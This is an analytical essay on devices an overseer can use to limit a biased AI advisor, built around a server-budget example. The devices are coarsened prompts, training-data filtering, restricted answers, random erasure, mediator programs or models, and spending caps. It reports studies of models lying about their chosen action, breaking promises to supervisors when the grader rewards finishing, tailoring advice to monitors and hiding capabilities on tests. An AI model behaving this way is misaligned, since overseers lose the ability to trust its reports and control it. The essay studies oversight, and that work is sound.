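Models can also mislead without being told to. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) tests 18 models in a simple game where each chooses an action and writes a message to the other player. In the paper's example, a model gains at the other player's expense if both choose A. The model chooses A, then writes that it has decided on B. The private information is the model's own choice, so the result is hard to compare with advice about demand.

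Most work on commitment studies persuasion, where the expert fixes or announces a reporting policy. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), language models acting as persuaders explain their policy during the conversation without committing to it beforehand. *Information Bargaining* (2025) also lets the receiver commit to a rule, and comes closest to testing arbitration. The researchers used only two of their five models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, in the main tests because the others didn't match known theoretical results closely enough. With those two, long-run persuasion came to resemble bargaining, and part of the sender's advantage came from going first.

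None of these studies varies the error rate of a channel, adds a garbling mediator or compares talk against a cap in the standard example. Nobody appears to have tested whether a language model that receives advice through a noisy channel would allow for the noise or make the same mistake as the students in Hong Kong.

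## Which device an overseer of an AI advisor can impose

An AI advisor usually sees only what software gives it, and its answers go only where someone has routed them. An overseer can therefore restrict it in ways a shop owner could never restrict a sales rep, such as cutting it off from every other source of information or leaving it only one way to send a message. But the owner knew what the rep wanted, and nobody is as sure what an AI model wants.

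Suppose a company asks an AI model each month how much to spend on servers. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1 million. The model's training penalised outages more heavily than waste, so it favours spending $100,000 more than the right amount. The finance director approves the spending and can change how the company uses the model, but she didn't build it. This is the coat example with thousands of dollars in place of coats, so the losses are the same: 0.0308 with ordinary talk, 0.0300 at best with noise or a mediator, 0.0087 with a cap and 0.0033 with coarsening.

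### Limiting what the model knows

The easiest way to coarsen the model's knowledge is to change its prompt, the text it receives with each request. The company controls software that can round the figures or leave out documents before the model reads them. But the theory requires that the model know only which fifth of the range contains the right amount. Vague inputs alone don't ensure this, because what the model knows also depends on what it can work out.

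Suppose the right amount is the total of requests from 100 teams, each for up to $10,000, and the software rounds every request to the nearest $2,000. The rounding errors mostly cancel out, so the model can still calculate the total to within about $12,000 in nineteen months out of twenty, far more precisely than a bracket $200,000 wide. The software could instead add up the requests and give the model only the bracket, but then the software has done the forecasting and the company hardly needs the model. A company that relies more on a model to draw conclusions from messy data therefore has less control over how precise those conclusions are.

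Models can also recover facts that nobody gave them. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a language model further on only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model identified the city as Paris and used that fact to answer other questions. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) finds that fairly simple programs can infer sensitive personal traits from ordinary Reddit comments, and suggests that large language models may do it better. If a finance director deletes last year's server bill from the prompt, the model might still reconstruct it from staff numbers and customer traffic.

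Another reason to withhold context doesn't depend on making the model honest. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who decides which patient details to show an AI that may be helpful or hostile. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment, and a new detail splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. A helpful AI might reveal that the smaller group is exactly the one that needs treatment, but a hostile one might claim that two-thirds of the larger group needs it and nobody else does. That claim fits the known total of 40%, so the designer can't catch the lie and treats the 60% who don't need it.

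An overseer can limit the damage a biased AI advisor does by revealing less to it. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees a detail that singles out 1% of them, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. A finance director could similarly give the model detailed data on one small division and set the rest of the budget without the model. She wouldn't have to know the model's bias, but she would give up most of what a good model could tell her.

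### Removing knowledge from the model itself

A developer can go further by removing text on a subject from the training data. The finance director can't do this to a model she rents, but she might choose one whose developer has done so.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents on hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, over ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

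Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical material from training data word by word. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead had the same effect as cutting computing power thirtyfold. Both kinds of filtering held back larger models more than smaller ones.

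That is less reassuring about future models than it sounds, because Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that the missing knowledge also takes less data to acquire as a model improves. They trained chess models on games in which nobody is ever in check. When the models first met a check, they ranked the move the player chose above all other legal replies in about two-thirds of games, almost as often as models with normal training. In related experiments, models that had received no training on how to answer a check learned to do so with less than 1% of the data a new model would need, or 3% to 8% counting a warm-up period that also left out that training.

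Filtering may also fail to remove the intended knowledge. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that removing the documents that supported particular facts lowered small models' accuracy on those facts by less than four percentage points.

The more serious problem for an advisor is that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. This month's server needs have to come through the prompt because they were never in the training data. Filtering can make a model ignorant of a whole subject, which is different from the rough knowledge of one quantity that coarsening requires.

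The two can work together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a database that only trusted users' models can search. A company could control precision the same way, by pairing a model that has little information about server costs with a database that returns those costs only in brackets. This is the AI measure closest to choosing the rep's survey.

Removing knowledge after training takes less compute but is less reliable. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls current methods immature. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary encyclopedia text undid one leading method. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead suppressed medical knowledge during the main training run. Restoring it to a one-billion-parameter model took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

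These tests mostly concern attackers who download a model and retrain it. An advisor running on a server doesn't retrain itself, so this weakness matters to the finance director mainly when somebody updates the model. What the model can infer from its prompt is a bigger risk for her.

### Fewer possible answers

The finance director could instead restrict what the model can say, for example by making it choose one of five spending brackets. Researchers proposed such limits long before current language models existed. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) cites a suggestion by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might be limited to "yes" and "no". In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke develop this into a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that its operators consider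 safe.

One proposal limits a very capable system to one-word answers, which give it little room to persuade people to release it from confinement. A series of harmless answers could still add up to a harmful message, so the proposal also requires the reward for each answer to be settled before the next question. The system then gains nothing by planning ahead.

Limiting an AI advisor to a short list of answers does little to reduce bias, because the list doesn't limit what the advisor knows. A model that knows the right amount can still exaggerate it, as the rep did when he secretly looked beyond his survey.

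Simple answers can also help because people misuse precise ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, had 150 loan specialists judge whether applicants would repay. Those who learned only whether an AI's score was above or below 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. Cutoffs of 30% and 70% worked less well. The AI had no bias here, so the gain came entirely from correcting human errors. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) offer a way to predict how well people will do under different arrangements from how often they decide correctly at each level of AI confidence.

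### Random errors in the channel

Channel noise must occur at a rate that doesn't depend on what the sender favours. The randomness in a language model's output doesn't meet this condition. The model draws each word, or part of a word, at random from a set of candidates, but the probabilities it calculates for them are part of its behaviour, and training changes them. If recommending $100,000 brings a low reward in training, the model will recommend it less often.

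A model that gives "$1 million" a very high probability might have almost no chance of writing "$100,000". The overseer can make unlikely answers more common by raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, but the model's own calculations still determine which answers are most common. She also can't state the error rate in advance, and it may change with every update to the model. This randomness is more like that of a rep who decides for himself when to mix up his messages.

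Real channel noise has to come from software outside the model. A program could use its own random number generator to blank out one answer in 126, regardless of its content. This is easier to arrange with an AI than with a rep, because a model with one output field and one turn can't send a second copy by another route. If the model can also send emails or edit shared files, that advantage disappears. The finance director must be unable to press "regenerate" or read the log before deciding, since either would undo the noise.

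Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that uses random erasure, but for another purpose. Occasionally, software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it can't gain by influencing them and does best by giving its honest estimate. In the server case, the company would sometimes ignore the model for a month, buy servers by its old method and record how much capacity it needed.

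This would address the cause of the bias, but only if the company can train the model and measure its own needs afterwards. It also works less well when forecasts affect the outcome. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulations, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the published forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when the oracle published a forecast of 6. The oracle learned to predict the profits of companies whose forecasts stayed hidden, but remained wrong about the others. Server forecasts could go wrong in the same way if teams tend to use whatever capacity they get.

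### A program or a second model in between

A fixed program can act as the mediator. It takes the model's figure, applies a published rule and gives the finance director a recommendation, which it occasionally picks at random. Anyone can inspect the code, and the program gains nothing from how many servers the company buys. Somebody else in the company has to run it, because the finance director must not see the original figure. In the standard example, such a program can do no better than the channel that drops one answer in 126.

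A second AI model could do more than a fixed program. It could read a long report, remove the persuasion and check the reasoning. But it may share the advisor's bias, especially if the two were trained similarly. As with human mediators, a model biased in the opposite direction is more useful, so the company might instruct the second model to favour thrift. The company would then have to know roughly how biased each model is.

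The advisor may also adapt to the second model, whose answers are easy to predict if anyone can query it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) analyses an advisor whose client may check the advice with a widely available AI. If the advisor can predict what that AI will recommend, he shifts his own recommendation to offset it, and he shifts it further when the client is more likely to consult the AI.

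*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) offers a more hopeful theoretical result. It considers a weaker model that can see how biased a stronger one is and chooses how to reward it. It shows that the designer can fix the available reward schemes so that the stronger model does exactly what the human wants, even if the weaker one also has an unknown bias. But the method requires the stronger model to respond to those rewards, and a company that rents a finished model may have no rewards to set.

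An AI intermediary can also help by controlling what people know before they report. In Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, two managers exaggerate to influence each other, and an assistant that shares the firm's aims has the company forecast. A precise forecast can make exaggeration more tempting, so the firm sometimes does better if the assistant gives the managers a vaguer forecast or withholds the forecast until both have reported.

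### Limits on what advice can authorise

The finance director could set the payment system to carry out any recommendation up to $900,000, the best cap for a bias of $100,000, and refuse anything higher. A written policy would be weaker, because she could still cut each recommendation before approving it. Bergemann and colleagues describe such a cap as a limit on spending, tool use or what a model may authorise.

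She can also set a sensible cap without knowing the exact bias. Under conditions that hold for moderate biases towards overspending, Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu of limits can beat a single cap at

1 − √(average bias² + variance of the bias)

Suppose the model is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of $200,000. The best cap is then about $859,000, and the company's loss is 0.0154. If the overseer knew which kind of model she had and set the cap accordingly, the average loss would be 0.0147, so not knowing adds only 0.0007. A survey with three brackets, divided at $200,000 and $800,000, would also get honest answers from either kind of model, but the loss would be 0.0193. Coarsening no longer beats the cap here because the brackets have to be wide enough for the larger bias.

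A company might want to test its models and give the more capable ones higher caps. This works if more capable models are less biased, because a less capable model can't fake the ability it would need to get a higher cap. If more capable models are more biased, they should get lower caps, but then a capable model can get a higher cap by hiding its ability on the test. Bergemann and colleagues find that in this case the company does best to set the same cap for every model.

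The cap has to apply to the month's total, or the model could split a $1.2 million purchase into two requests. Exceptions can also encourage false reports. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that if a guardrail changes what an agent does but leaves the blocked action reachable by another report, honest reporting is no longer the best choice. If purchases marked "emergency" may exceed the cap, anyone who wants a larger purchase has a reason to use that label. Abolishing the exception removes that incentive, but also blocks larger purchases in real emergencies.

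A cap on spending also restricts only the amount spent, so the model might still recommend the wrong supplier or a five-year contract. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) warns that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers keep formal approval. For example, a finance director who approves one of three plans written by the model may have less control over the decision than her approval suggests.

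### An advisor without a fixed bias

The theory assumes that both sides know the bias and that it never changes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls the first assumption unrealistic for AI systems, and there is now evidence against the second.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader (the program that scores a model's work) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained other copies on documents in which the two preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using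 it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues treat this tendency as a property of a model in a particular kind of task, because the same model may behave differently in other tasks. They also cite signs of it in models from several developers, which gives reason to doubt that a second model would be a neutral mediator. A model that monitors the advisor is a grader in their sense, so the advisor might tailor its advice to the monitor.

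The server advisor could therefore lean towards overspending when its prompt mentions outages and towards underspending when it mentions a cost audit. Five equal brackets would still work, because the model reports truthfully under them at any bias of up to $100,000 in either direction. A cap limits only overspending, so the finance director would need to add a minimum. Noise works worst, because the best error rate depends on the exact bias. If the bias changes direction, the errors fall on the wrong message and make communication worse.

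Real advice also involves more than one number. A model's advice may be biased about the supplier even if it is unbiased about the amount, and brackets for the amount do not correct that bias.

The theory also assumes that the advisor responds strategically to how people use its reports, but the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly didn't. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether language models depart from equilibrium in the same ways people do.

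If the server advisor always adds $100,000 to its request, the finance director can estimate the excess from past months and subtract it, instead of using any of the four devices. But if the developer trains the model on which requests get approved, the model may learn to ask for more, and subtraction will stop working. Subtraction also fails without warning if a new prompt changes the bias. A cap still limits overspending in both cases, which is a strong argument for it.

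### Deliberate errors when the stakes are high

With the best noisy channel, the company buys $100,000 worth of servers whenever no answer arrives, even in months when it needs $1 million worth, so the largest possible error is $900,000. The largest possible error is $350,000 under ordinary talk and $100,000 with either the cap or five brackets.

Squared error already weights large mistakes heavily, but perhaps not heavily enough. A lost answer causes an average loss of 0.243. Noise still saves 0.0008 per decision, or 0.105 per lost answer. If lost answers do over 43% more damage than the formula assumes, as one badly timed outage could easily cause, the company would be better off without noise. At 10,000 automated purchases a day, a company would lose about 79 answers daily.

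The person responsible for the decision also can't know when an error has happened, because the method works only if she can't tell a lost answer from deliberate silence. An auditor could open the log afterwards, but that wouldn't help a patient who had already received the wrong dose. Dreyfuss and Hoong emphasize simplifying AI scores without deceiving anyone. Brackets and caps have the same advantage, because the finance director can know exactly what they leave out. Deliberate error is hard to defend for medical treatment, safety equipment or anything else that can't be reversed, but it is easier to accept for many small purchases that the company can correct next month.

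### Which devices are realistic

Caps are the most realistic choice. The company can set them with only a rough estimate of the bias and enforce them outside the model, and they limit the damage even if the model doesn't behave as the theory predicts. They work best when the main danger is an excess of something measurable, such as money or access. The company has to track the total, resist exceptions and accept that it will sometimes allow too little.

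Coarsening through the prompt ranks next, although it could bring the largest gain in the server example. It should rank first when the model has no other source for the key fact and a database can supply that fact as a range. The company should check whether the model can infer more than it is supposed to know. The company could ask the model for exact estimates of past needs in a setting where nothing depends on the answer, though this test could fail if the model hides its abilities. Filtering training data is better suited to keeping a model ignorant of a dangerous subject, and removing knowledge after training is too fragile to rely on alone.

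A fixed program is a more trustworthy mediator than a second model, and is easy to install if the advisor's answer is a number. The company gains very little from it when the bias is $100,000, but the program can apply different rules to different answers, which helps in some other games. A second model makes sense when someone has to interpret a long report, provided the company has tested whether that model's errors differ from the advisor's.

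Randomly dropping the advisor's answers ranks last, even though a programmer could set it up in an afternoon. It needs a strategic advisor with a known bias, a user who allows for missing answers, and decisions where a bad error is tolerable. It works best when the bias is between $250,000 and $500,000, but even then a cap does better, so noise is worth considering only if the company can't bind itself to a cap.
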